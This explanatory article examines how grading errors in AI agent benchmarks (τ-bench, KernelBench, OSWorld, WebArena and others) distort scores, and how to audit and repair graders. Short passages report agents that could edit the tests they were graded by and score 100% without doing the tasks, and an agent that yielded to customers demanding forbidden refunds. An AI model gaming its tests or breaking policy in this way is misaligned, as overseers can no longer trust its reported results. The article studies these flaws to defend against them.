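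According to a leaderboard at Princeton University, 24 of the 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)* have known faults. The leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removes them and keeps the other 26. Some of the removed tasks had reference answers that broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling flights the agent wasn't allowed to cancel.

The corrections to τ²-bench did not stop an idle agent from passing. Zhang and colleagues audited 146 airline and banking tasks, and an idle agent got full marks on 23 of the airline tasks, or about 46% of them, compared with the original 38%. On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a run with a required step missing. It caught an average of 53% of the near-misses on those tasks. On the remaining 89 tasks with a full set of cases, it gave the right verdict every time.

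To distinguish a refusal from silence, a grader needs evidence that the agent told the customer no. A model judge could look for this in the conversation, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows why it shouldn't replace the database check. Two people labelled 120 conversations from τ²-bench and found 11 in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. The model judge passed at least ten of them. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred, but it would also count an idle agent's silence as a correct refusal. Code could therefore check for forbidden changes while a judge checks the explanation.

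The author could also rewrite the task so that the customer makes a permitted request after the forbidden one. An agent that does nothing would then leave the permitted request undone and fail the ordinary database comparison.

### KernelBench and narrow inputs

Wrong solutions can also pass because the checker tests too few kinds of input. In KernelBench, models write GPU kernels, small programs that do numerical work on graphics processors. The checker runs the model's kernel and a reference program on five sets of random numbers and accepts the kernel if the outputs are close enough.

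*KernelBench* (2025) reports an experiment behind its choice of five input sets. Of 100 generated kernels, 50 were correct on all five sets and also on all 100 sets in a longer test. Another 19 gave wrong values every time. The experiment supports the claim that five sets work as well as 100 of the same kind, but it can't reveal a fault that this kind of input never triggers.

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) give two examples of how a wrong kernel can pass the checker. The official inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel that leaves out ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can still pass. Another task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in the list, the average share is about 0.0000025, but the checker allows an error of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

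To estimate the effect on scores, Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated kernels and write tests that would expose them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on a published collection of kernels. The original checker overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

Some of this may depend on how general a kernel has to be. The official checker keeps the size and memory layout of each input fixed. Zhu and colleagues objected that a correct kernel should also work when these vary. If a task only needs a kernel for one size, failing at other sizes isn't necessarily an error.

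Du and colleagues instead tested the checker on mutants, which they made by introducing 10,303 small faults into correct kernels for 188 problems. They discarded mutants that didn't compile or that duplicated another program, and counted the rest only if they had found a valid input that exposed the fault, which left 7,384. The official checker missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%. It missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults but 78.6% of the faults in numerical precision, many of which were too small to exceed its tolerance.

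No known input exposed another 869 mutants. If all of these were real faults, the checker's miss rate would be about 26%. Both figures are compatible with the 31 points, which were measured on kernels that a model wrote and therefore depend on which mistakes the model makes.

A revision called KernelBench-Verified added four hidden kinds of input and a tighter tolerance. According to Du and colleagues, the new inputs raised the detection rate by 4.0 points, and the tighter tolerance raised it by 4.5. Choosing inputs based on which mutants they caught worked better. Two inputs per problem chosen this way caught 98.0% of the mutants, and 94.8% of mutants not used to choose the inputs, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs.

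### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

An agent may also pass without doing the work if it can read the answers or alter the tests. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, kept its tests where the agent could change them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, whose graders used test results from an environment the agent could modify.

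The general defence is to keep tests and reference answers outside the agent's environment and grade a copy of the agent's outcome on a clean machine after the agent has stopped. The benchmark should also remove files and data from earlier runs, which may contain answers. The verdict should rest on evidence that the work was done, such as a record in the application's database, not on the agent's report or a success message the agent could have produced.

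Separating the agent from the grader doesn't improve the checker. As Abrich points out, an agent can bill a coworker twice without touching the grader. The extra request appears only in the application's data, so the checker has to look for it there.

### Revising a checker in both directions

Each new test that blocks a false accept can also create a false reject. At the extreme, a checker that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

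Checkers written by language models often reject correct solutions as well as wrong ones. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. For the nine models with detailed records, about 90% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In some cases, the model had never confirmed that its checker would accept any correct solution.

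Yin and colleagues score a checker by adding the percentage of correct solutions it accepts to the percentage of wrong solutions it rejects, then subtracting 100. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100. The best model in their main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1.

Both errors can appear while an author repairs one checker, as in the expense workbook example. The original version checks only the new sheet, so it misses damage to the old one. The first revision requires the old sheet's data in the saved file to match the original byte for byte. But another spreadsheet program may store the same cells differently, so a correct solution can now fail. The second revision compares the values that the cells display.

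| Solution | Should pass? | Original | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right total, saved in the author's spreadsheet program | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Right total, saved in another program | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Right total, but column C sorted by itself | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Right total, but the old formulas replaced by their values | No | Pass | Fail | Pass |

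The second revision fixes the false reject but brings back a false accept. A sheet with plain values in place of formulas looks the same, but its figures won't update if someone corrects an expense. An author who reran only the two correct solutions after this change would see both pass and might release the checker. Running all four cases shows that the checker also has to compare the formulas.

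The same problem arises in published graders. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) proposed testing kernels on a much wider range of random inputs. Its method caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. When Du and colleagues reconstructed the method from the paper, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Two correct kernels can round differently because they add the same numbers in a different order, and with very large inputs of mixed sign, the difference can exceed the tolerance. The original code wasn't public, so the reconstruction may differ from it. But even if the 15 correct kernels were a random sample, passing all of them would be compatible with a false-reject rate of up to 18%.

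Model judges can also go from passing wrong solutions to failing correct ones. The strongest judge in Im's study passed six of the 11 conversations with forbidden changes. When given the airline's policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested its checkers on valid and invalid outputs. The checkers accepted all 7,065 valid outputs and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones. They accepted numerical errors of 0.99 times the permitted size and rejected errors of 1.01 times that size. However, the valid outputs were versions of the reference output, so the test provides little evidence about whether the checkers would accept correct answers that look quite different.

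Old attempts by agents can supply more varied cases. After Abrich added a count to AppWorld's tests to catch duplicate requests, he regraded 17 earlier attempts. The original and revised tests passed the same 13. Twelve of those had made exactly the same changes as the reference solution, so they were unlikely to reveal a correct solution that the revised tests would wrongly reject. The thirteenth had also started playing music that nobody had asked for, but both versions of the tests still passed it.

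## Auditing verdicts and maintaining graders after release

Test cases reveal mistakes a grader can make. To learn how often it makes them, someone has to regrade a sample of the runs it scored. The error rate can change after release, because websites, programs and the grader's own code change.

### Sampling and marking recorded runs

Suppose a benchmark has recorded 800 passes and 200 failures, and its maintainers have time to review 120 runs. A random sample would contain only about 24 failures. Drawing 60 passes and 60 failures is better, because false accepts occur only among the passes and false rejects only among the failures. If the reviewers find three false accepts and nine false rejects, the estimated error rate is 5% for passes and 15% for failures. That implies about 40 false accepts and 30 false rejects in the full set, or 7% of all verdicts. Dividing the 12 errors by 120 would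 give 10%, which is too high because failures make up half the sample but only a fifth of the runs.

With samples this small, each rate needs an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of errors found, n is the number of runs reviewed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the example, it runs from 1.7% to 13.7% for passes and from 8.1% to 26.1% for failures.

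The Wilson formula for confidence intervals assumes that runs are independent, but several runs of one task aren't, since one faulty checker can misjudge them all. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) had engineers rate 58 verdicts on 30 coding tasks. They rated 40 correct (69%), 13 arguable and five wrong. By resampling whole tasks, the team got an interval of 53% to 83% for the share rated correct. The Wilson formula would have given a narrower interval of 56% to 79%.

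In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed the agent for omitting details that the task never mentioned. But each task had only one rater, who could see the grader's reasoning. Rosset and colleagues found that people who see a judge's reasoning often change their minds, so reviewers should mark a run before they see the verdict. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as members of an organisation, recorded its reviewers' opinions before and after they saw the model judge's ruling. Before seeing it, they agreed with the judge on 93.1% of rulings, with a kappa of 0.71.

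*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also hid which model produced each run. To test three judges that look for overeager behaviour, it sampled ten runs per judge: four that the judge flagged, three that it didn't, and three borderline cases. It then weighted the results by the size of each group. In one disagreement, the rubric counted any edit to a file, but the reviewer ignored edits that seemed immaterial. If two people mark each run separately, a mistake like this shows up as a disagreement that a third person can settle.

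Reviewers also need the option to answer "unclear", or they will have to guess when evidence is missing. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that checks computer-use runs, disagreed with the official labels on 81 runs. One of the models that re-marked these runs without seeing either verdict could answer "unsure". It gave a definite verdict on 51 runs and matched VeriCUA on 34 of them. An audit should report its unclear cases separately, so that readers can calculate how much the error rate would rise if all those cases were errors.

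Some runs need to be audited by an expert. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, the task writers explained why an agent had failed, and other reviewers checked their explanations against the runs. After reviewing about 60 runs, they had found correct results that the graders had rejected. The team concluded that finding such errors takes both time and knowledge of the field.

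### The July 2026 audit of 150 failures

Dong and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They took 93 failures from Lù and colleagues' collection of web-agent runs and 57 from three agents' published runs on OSWorld-Verified. Reviewers sorted each failure into one of four categories: the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected correct work, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear.

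Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs: the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or why the agent had failed, and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. Nobody saw anyone else's labels. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

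In the table, "wrong failures" combines false rejects and broken tasks. The intervals for individual benchmarks are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | What the grader inspects | Failures reviewed | False rejects | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong failures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of files and programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (10–29%) |
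| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (10–42%) |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (5–32%) |
| WorkArena | Database records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% (0–14%) |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (10–42%) |
| All | – | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% (10–22%) |

Overall, 10.7% of the failures were false rejects (interval 6.7% to 16.6%) and 4.7% came from broken tasks (2.3% to 9.3%). If the verdicts in all five unclear cases were also wrong, the total would rise from 15.3% to 18.7%. In one false reject, a WebArena agent had correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. In one broken task, an AssistantBench agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, from another.

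The reviewers agreed less than these totals might suggest. The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of all runs (kappa 0.71), but their kappa on why agents had failed was only 0.41. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the human groups agreed with each other on 85.6% (kappa 0.59) and with the models on 76.0% to 81.7% (kappa 0.19 to 0.32). These runs were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models. However, the models disagreed about the verdict on only about 11 of them, so each human group must have disagreed with both models on at least eight runs. The 46 runs that no person reviewed may therefore contain errors that both models missed.

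The reviewers also differed on how common the errors were. On the 104 shared runs, GPT-5.5 judged the failure verdict wrong in 13.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet in 7.7%, while the two human groups did so in 20.2% and 13.5%. The published interval accounts for sampling error but not for this disagreement. The reviewers also knew the grader's verdict, because every run in the audit was a recorded failure. Including some recorded passes would have hidden the verdict and allowed the audit to measure false accepts as well.

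Dong and colleagues had the models repeat their part of the audit without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and detected 8 false rejects, down from 14. Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts and detected 6, down from 10. Their kappa fell to 0.60. If a benchmark publishes only actions and text, outside reviewers will probably miss many of its grading errors.

The most common single cause of the 122 real failures, seen in 36 runs, was an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only 17 runs failed because the agent couldn't carry out a sensible plan, for example because it clicked the wrong control, while 43 failed because of poor planning or misread requirements. Developers can't tell from a pass rate alone which of these problems to fix.

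### Whether tailored checkers did better

The audit doesn't show that tailored checkers make fewer false rejects in general. OSWorld and WorkArena, which both use tailored checkers, together had eight false rejects in 81 failures (9.9%), while the three benchmarks that rely more on comparing answers had eight in 69 (11.6%). Tailored checkers look better when WorkArena's database checks are compared only with WebArena's largely string-based grading. All five false rejects in that pair were WebArena's, which would happen only about 2% of the time if both graders were equally likely to be wrong. But of the ten possible pairings of the five benchmarks, this one favours tailored checkers the most.

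The tasks also differ. WorkArena's instructions state every value the agent has to enter, so there are few correct outcomes for a checker to miss. A false reject can happen only when the agent has completed the task correctly, so false rejects make up a smaller share of recorded failures when agents rarely succeed. If a grader rejects 20% of correct outcomes, an agent that does 80 of 100 tasks correctly gets 16 false rejects among 36 recorded failures (44%), while an agent that does 10 correctly gets 2 among 92 (2%). AssistantBench may have had no false rejects simply because agents there seldom found a correct answer.

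The audit also leaves out false accepts, as did OpenAI's audit of tasks that o3 kept failing. WorkArena's clean record covers only its rejections, and Abrich found that the same checker could pass forms with an unrequested field filled in. Zhang and colleagues ran deliberately altered solutions through the official graders of several benchmarks and found that the graders were too lenient more often than too strict. One checker in Agents' Last Exam passed an analysis whose survival times had been replaced by random numbers. Another checked for genes that differ between groups but didn't penalise wrong ones. A review of recorded failures can't find either fault, because both lead to wrong work being recorded as a pass.

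A direct comparison would apply per-task checkers and exact-match grading to the same runs, then have reviewers check a sample of each grader's passes and failures for errors. Because the tasks and agents would be identical, any difference in error rates would come from the graders.

### Websites that change after release

A checker that was correct at release can start to reject correct work when a website changes. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. Many checkers located information by its position in a page's code or by its class names. After a redesign, an agent could still do the task, but the checker would look in the wrong place.

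They report that this understated the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points on that section. But 28% of the section's 46 tasks is 13, the number of broken tasks, so the figure is right only if UI-TARS would have passed all of them. That is unlikely for an agent that later scored 40% on the whole repaired benchmark. The figure is best read as an upper limit on how much the broken tasks lowered its score.

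Stored answers also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 tasks from live websites. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as measuring global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the team's network. The paper suggests storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot, which would let a reviewer see whether the answer had gone out of date or was wrong from the start.

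Removing unusable tasks also changes the score. The agent in *Back to Basics* (2026) passed 60.3% of all 643 WebVoyager tasks, but 69.2% of the 536 left after the team removed outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the team's network. The team based each removal on the website or the task's wording, never on whether its agent had passed. This prevents it from dropping tasks just because they were hard, but the 69.2% still isn't directly comparable with another agent's score on all 643.

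Other evaluators were less careful, and changed WebVoyager but still called their results WebVoyager scores. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the benchmark's creators had stopped maintaining it, so each company made its own changes. Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one for at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

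### The repair of OSWorld

XLANG Lab repaired its own benchmark, OSWorld. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 problems that outside users had reported in the 15 months after release. About ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs.

To cope with redesigned websites, they changed some checks to read the web address instead of the page's code, allowed approximate matches between addresses, and marked tasks that were likely to break again. They moved some tasks away from websites that blocked agents. For booking tasks, they extended the booking period from four months to at least eight and improved the calculation of relative dates.

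The team also made checkers accept more correct outcomes. One task was to join two data files, with no instruction on what to do with the header rows, so the checker now accepts any valid way of joining the files. Another was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the checker's result had depended on the spacing of the blank line between them. A third was to customise the background of VS Code. The team had declared this impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it.

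Some failures came from the setup. In one task, the agent had to insert a picture at the cursor, which the setup script was supposed to place on the ninth line. If the word processor opened slowly, the script pressed the arrow keys too early and the cursor ended up somewhere else. The revised setup waits for the program to open.

XLANG Lab says that when it revised OSWorld, it mainly changed graders, and changed instructions only when necessary, to keep scores comparable with earlier ones. Epoch AI, which reviewed every task in a later version, says that the revision updated most of the instructions and that a further 10% or so changed afterwards. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but either way, agents tested on the later version faced a somewhat different test, so some of the apparent progress on OSWorld may come from changes to the benchmark.

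Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors after the revision. In one, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires pick-up and return at noon. In another, the user asks to zoom out a little from a spreadsheet, and the checker passes any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Dong and colleagues' eight false rejects on OSWorld also came from the revised version. In a separate test on OSWorld, *VeriCUA* passed 28 runs that the official checkers had failed, and about 18 of them were correct.

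Faults like these matter more as agents improve. In July 2025 the best agent passed 60.76% of the revised tasks. In November 2026 the largest model in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) passed 88.6% of 361 tasks, which leaves about 41 failures. If Epoch AI's 10% figure still applied, about 36 tasks would have serious errors. They wouldn't all be among the 41 failures, since some faults help agents pass and the maintainers may have fixed others. But a few faulty tasks could easily change which of two leading agents ranks higher.

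### Failures that nobody graded

A score can also be wrong because the grader never ran. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for the benchmark, and Generalist, meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader might conclude that making an agent general greatly reduces its performance.

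Liu found that most of Generalist's disadvantage came from how it ended conversations. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent takes an action that formally ends the conversation, such as handing the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent one last message and exited, so the signal never came. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's, and HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures.

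Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to every run. Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but in all 23 newly passing runs the agent had made the required change. The rescoring shows that the original comparison was unfair to Generalist. It is weaker evidence that the two scaffolds are equally good at customer service, because the tie depends partly on tasks that an agent that does nothing could also pass.

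HAL's stored runs could also lead a reviewer to credit the agent with work the grader did. τ-bench's grader performs the reference actions in the same environment the agent used to find out what the database should look like, and HAL saved those actions in the agent's record. They appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent called no tools, but the record shows the full correct sequence. Liu recommends labelling each recorded action with its source.

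HAL's maintainers reproduced these findings and added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks. They left the published scores as they were.

### Finding faults by reading transcripts

HAL stored the ungraded runs as ordinary zeros, so the fault didn't show in the scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators should routinely study transcripts as well as outcomes. They recommend deciding what question the analysis should answer, confirming that the transcripts contain the necessary evidence, and writing a rubric that people test on fresh transcripts. The last step is to compare how often a behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If agents cheat only in runs that fail anyway, for example, cheating hasn't inflated the score.

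They applied this to 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. They looked first at tasks that agents almost never passed and at tasks where stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then had language models review failed runs using the policy and the answer key, and checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: expected actions that broke the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, and errors in the database or grading.

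Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Most of this increase comes from dividing by half as many tasks. On average, agents consistently passed about 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so they had consistently passed almost none of the removed ones. Faulty answer keys would produce this pattern, but so would removing any 25 very hard tasks, and the search started with tasks that agents nearly always failed. The case for the higher figure therefore depends on whether the individual faults are real.

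Independent reviews mostly agreed with the researchers about which 25 tasks were faulty. A separate team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. The models are useful for narrowing the search, but removing every task that one of them flagged would discard about ten that the researchers considered sound.

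Agents with similar scores also behaved differently in the transcripts. In some tasks, the simulated airline customer presses the agent for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed a similar share of tasks consistently, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

A model that reads transcripts is another grader that can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues accept that it needs checking, but argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. This argument is persuasive when the model cites evidence that a person can look up, such as a policy rule and the action that broke it. It is less persuasive when the model judges whether an instruction is ambiguous, since people disagree about that too.

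### Versions, regrading and published changes

An agent's score depends on the task's wording, the environment and the grader, so a benchmark should give all three a joint version number and print it beside the score. Dong and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend disclosing the operating system, the application versions and the software that runs the agent, and keeping them the same across runs. Running each reference solution on a schedule would catch many broken tasks before anyone publishes a score, because a solution that used to pass and now fails shows that something has changed.

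Maintainers who repair a grader can regrade old runs only if they saved what the agents produced. Shahidi and colleagues hadn't stored their agents' code changes, so they had to run agents again before they could test other graders. Maintainers also need new runs when the instruction or environment has changed, because the agents might have acted differently.

Regrading can change a ranking even when the repair is correct. A grading fix for τ²-bench's banking tasks turned some failures into passes and no passes into failures. Some agents gained more than others, so the fix reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings on the leaderboard and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth to a tie for fifth. The earlier changes to the airline tasks had changed the scores of the models Liu regraded by between −7 and +2.5 points and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The list of changes included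 those fixes but no warning that old and new scores weren't comparable.

The regrading program can have faults of its own. τ²-bench has telephone support tasks that an agent can do alone, without a simulated customer. The program recognised these solo runs by one exact agent name. Four files had a slightly different agent name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every recorded use of those tools failed. The program issued warnings but still printed scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low.

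Repairing a grader can introduce new faults. Of the seven scoring faults that *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found in its own software, one appeared during the repair of another. Before testing a repair, maintainers can regrade the saved runs with the old grader. If it doesn't reproduce the old verdicts, the fault is in the saved files or the regrading program. They should then run the repaired grader on the collection of correct and wrong solutions.

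The maintainers should publish the verdicts that changed as well as the new scores. In an invented example, two agents attempted the same 200 tasks.

| Agent | Old passes | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | New passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 9 | 1 | 128 |
| B | 124 | 6 | 7 | 123 |

Agent B's total hardly changes, although 13 of its verdicts have changed. Other people can check whether those changes were right if they have a list of the tasks. When too much has changed for old scores to be useful, a separate leaderboard is clearer. τ²-bench did this for version 2.0, and XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark.

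Corrections also need to reach people who have already downloaded the runs. A warning on a website won't reach them, so Liu suggests listing the known errors and affected runs in a file added to the dataset.

Finally, each score should come with the share of runs that the grader examined. HAL's entry for Generalist could have read "30% passed, 51% graded", and readers could then have seen that something was wrong without decrypting an archive or replaying a conversation.

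## How grading errors change measured capability

A leaderboard shows only pass rates, and the same grading errors can raise one agent's pass rate and lower another's. The result depends on three quantities. The agent's true success rate is p. The false-accept rate, a, is the share of wrong outcomes that the grader passes. The false-reject rate, b, is the share of correct outcomes that it fails. Correct outcomes add p(1 − b) to the pass rate and wrong ones add (1 − p)a, so the expected pass rate is

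q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If a checker passes a fraction a of failed attempts and rejects a fraction b of successful ones, an agent that never succeeds scores a, and an agent that always succeeds scores 1 − b. Each percentage point of true improvement therefore adds only 1 − a − b points to the score. With a = 5% and b = 10%, agents that succeed on 60% and 70% of attempts score 56% and 64.5%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5.

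Some graders shrink the measured gap between agents much more. On one set of web attempts, the Universal Verifier, the model judge described earlier, passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. At those rates, a 10-point gap in true success rates would be measured as 6.1 points, and a benchmark would need roughly 2.7 times as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence.

If a grader passes a fraction a of failed attempts and fails a fraction b of successful ones, the pass rate equals the true success rate p only when p = a/(a + b). The grader overstates the success rate of agents below that point and understates it for agents above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a = 30% and b = 10%, which puts the point at 75%. As agents improve, the same grader can therefore go from overstating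 their success rate to understating it.

### Why flaws gather among the last failures

False rejects make up a growing share of recorded failures as agents improve, as the previous section noted. That share is

pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

The table gives the results for b = 10% and a = 0.

| True success | Pass rate | True failures per 100 attempts | False rejects per 100 attempts | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
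|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 70 | 3 | 4% |
| 60% | 54% | 40 | 6 | 13% |
| 90% | 81% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

The agent in the last row actually fails a tenth as often as the one above it, but its recorded failures are only a little over 40% lower, at 10.9 per 100 attempts compared with 19. No agent's expected score can exceed 90%, so scores can level off while agents are still improving.

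Scores stall more abruptly if the errors are confined to particular tasks. Suppose ten of 100 checkers reject everything and the other 90 are perfect. An agent that can already do those 90 tasks won't score any higher by learning to do the last ten. OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Agents do pass some flawed tasks, so scores above 83.6% are possible, but much of the remaining room for improvement was in the flawed tasks.

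In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and exam problems, the physicists blamed the grader or the question in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four.

The same model had a published score of 32.3% on 70 research-level challenges from CritPt. The team tested it on 56 of them, grading its answers against reference solutions that the team's own physicists had derived, and it scored 82.6% before anyone changed a question. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall. The team didn't have the official solutions or the original verdicts, so it couldn't trace individual errors. But a difference this large is hard to explain without many false rejects.

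When an agent fails unexpectedly, people tend to suspect the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which uses coding agents to revive old software, reports 28 faults in its own graders, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had initially blamed the model.

### Three denominators for one error

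Dong and colleagues audited a sample of recorded failures and found that 10.7% were false rejects. To convert this figure to b, which is the share of correct outcomes that are falsely rejected, a reader also needs the pass rate.

If a benchmark's pass rate is 60%, the other 40% of attempts are recorded as failures. If 10.7% of those failures are false rejects, they make up 4.3% of all attempts. Assuming no false accepts, the true success rate is then about 64.3%, and b is 4.3/64.3, or 6.7%. The same audit result gives a very different b at other pass rates.

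| Pass rate | True success | False-reject rate b |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.6% | 30% |
| 60% | 64.3% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 1.2% |

The audit combined five benchmarks with different pass rates, so none of these rows describes an actual benchmark. The audit's sampling error also makes these estimates uncertain. At a 60% pass rate, its interval of 6.7% to 16.6% gives a true success rate between 62.7% and 66.6%.

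If reviewers sample passes as well as failures, they can estimate true success without a or b. If g is the share of passes that are wrong and f is the share of failures that are wrong, then

p = q(1 − g) + (1 − q)f.

In the previous section's invented benchmark, the grader passed 800 attempts, 5% of them wrongly, and failed 200, 15% of them wrongly. True success is 760 + 30 = 790 out of 1,000 attempts, so the recorded 80% is only one percentage point too high. But the grader passed 40 of the 210 wrong outcomes, so a is 19%, even though those 40 are only 5% of all passes.

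A third denominator is the total number of attempts. The *FrontierPhysics* reviewers found that nine of 168 runs, or 5.4%, were wrongly marked as failures. This figure is the easiest to use because correcting those verdicts raises the overall pass rate by 5.4 points.

### When errors differ between agents

If the false-reject and false-accept rates are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, grading errors shrink the gaps between agents' scores but don't change their expected ranking. If the rates differ between agents, the ranking can change. Suppose agent A succeeds on 70% of attempts and the grader rejects 15% of its correct work, perhaps because it formats its answers unusually. Agent B succeeds on 65%, and the grader rejects 5% of its correct work. With no false accepts, A scores 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% and B scores 0.65 × 0.95 = 61.75%. A ranks below B despite being the better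 agent, and running more tasks would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Two agents can have different error rates under the same grader because they use different methods or succeed on different tasks. For example, faulty spreadsheet checkers will lower the score most for an agent that excels at spreadsheets.

In a τ-bench comparison of the Generalist and Tool-Calling scaffolds, half of Generalist's runs went ungraded. The original grading missed about 30% of Generalist's successes under the benchmark's own rule, but almost none of Tool-Calling's. Liu found that grading every run reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among the 27 sets of runs with the two scaffolds.

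The physics study found a much larger change on PHYBench, whose grader gives partial credit based on how closely two formulas match. The grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) when the stored answer was √6P/18, although the two are equal. Under the original grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%. With a model judge and without 13 flawed questions, they scored 89.9%, 87.6% and 90.2%, respectively.

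Ansari and colleagues looked for flawed questions only among those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time, so removing them may have favored that model. But removing 13 questions could have raised its score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so most of the rise must have come from the new grading and prompts. The top two corrected scores differ by only 0.3 points, which is too little to establish which model is best, but GPT-5.6-Sol's original 20-point deficit was clearly misleading.

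Most adjacent agents on a leaderboard are much closer together than that. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose patches another team had retested with stronger tests. Those tests rejected 10.8% to 23.2% of the patches that had passed, depending on the agent. Some of the rejections are debatable, as explained earlier, but the rate varied between agents by more than chance would explain. The typical spread was about two points, while neighboring agents' scores were usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

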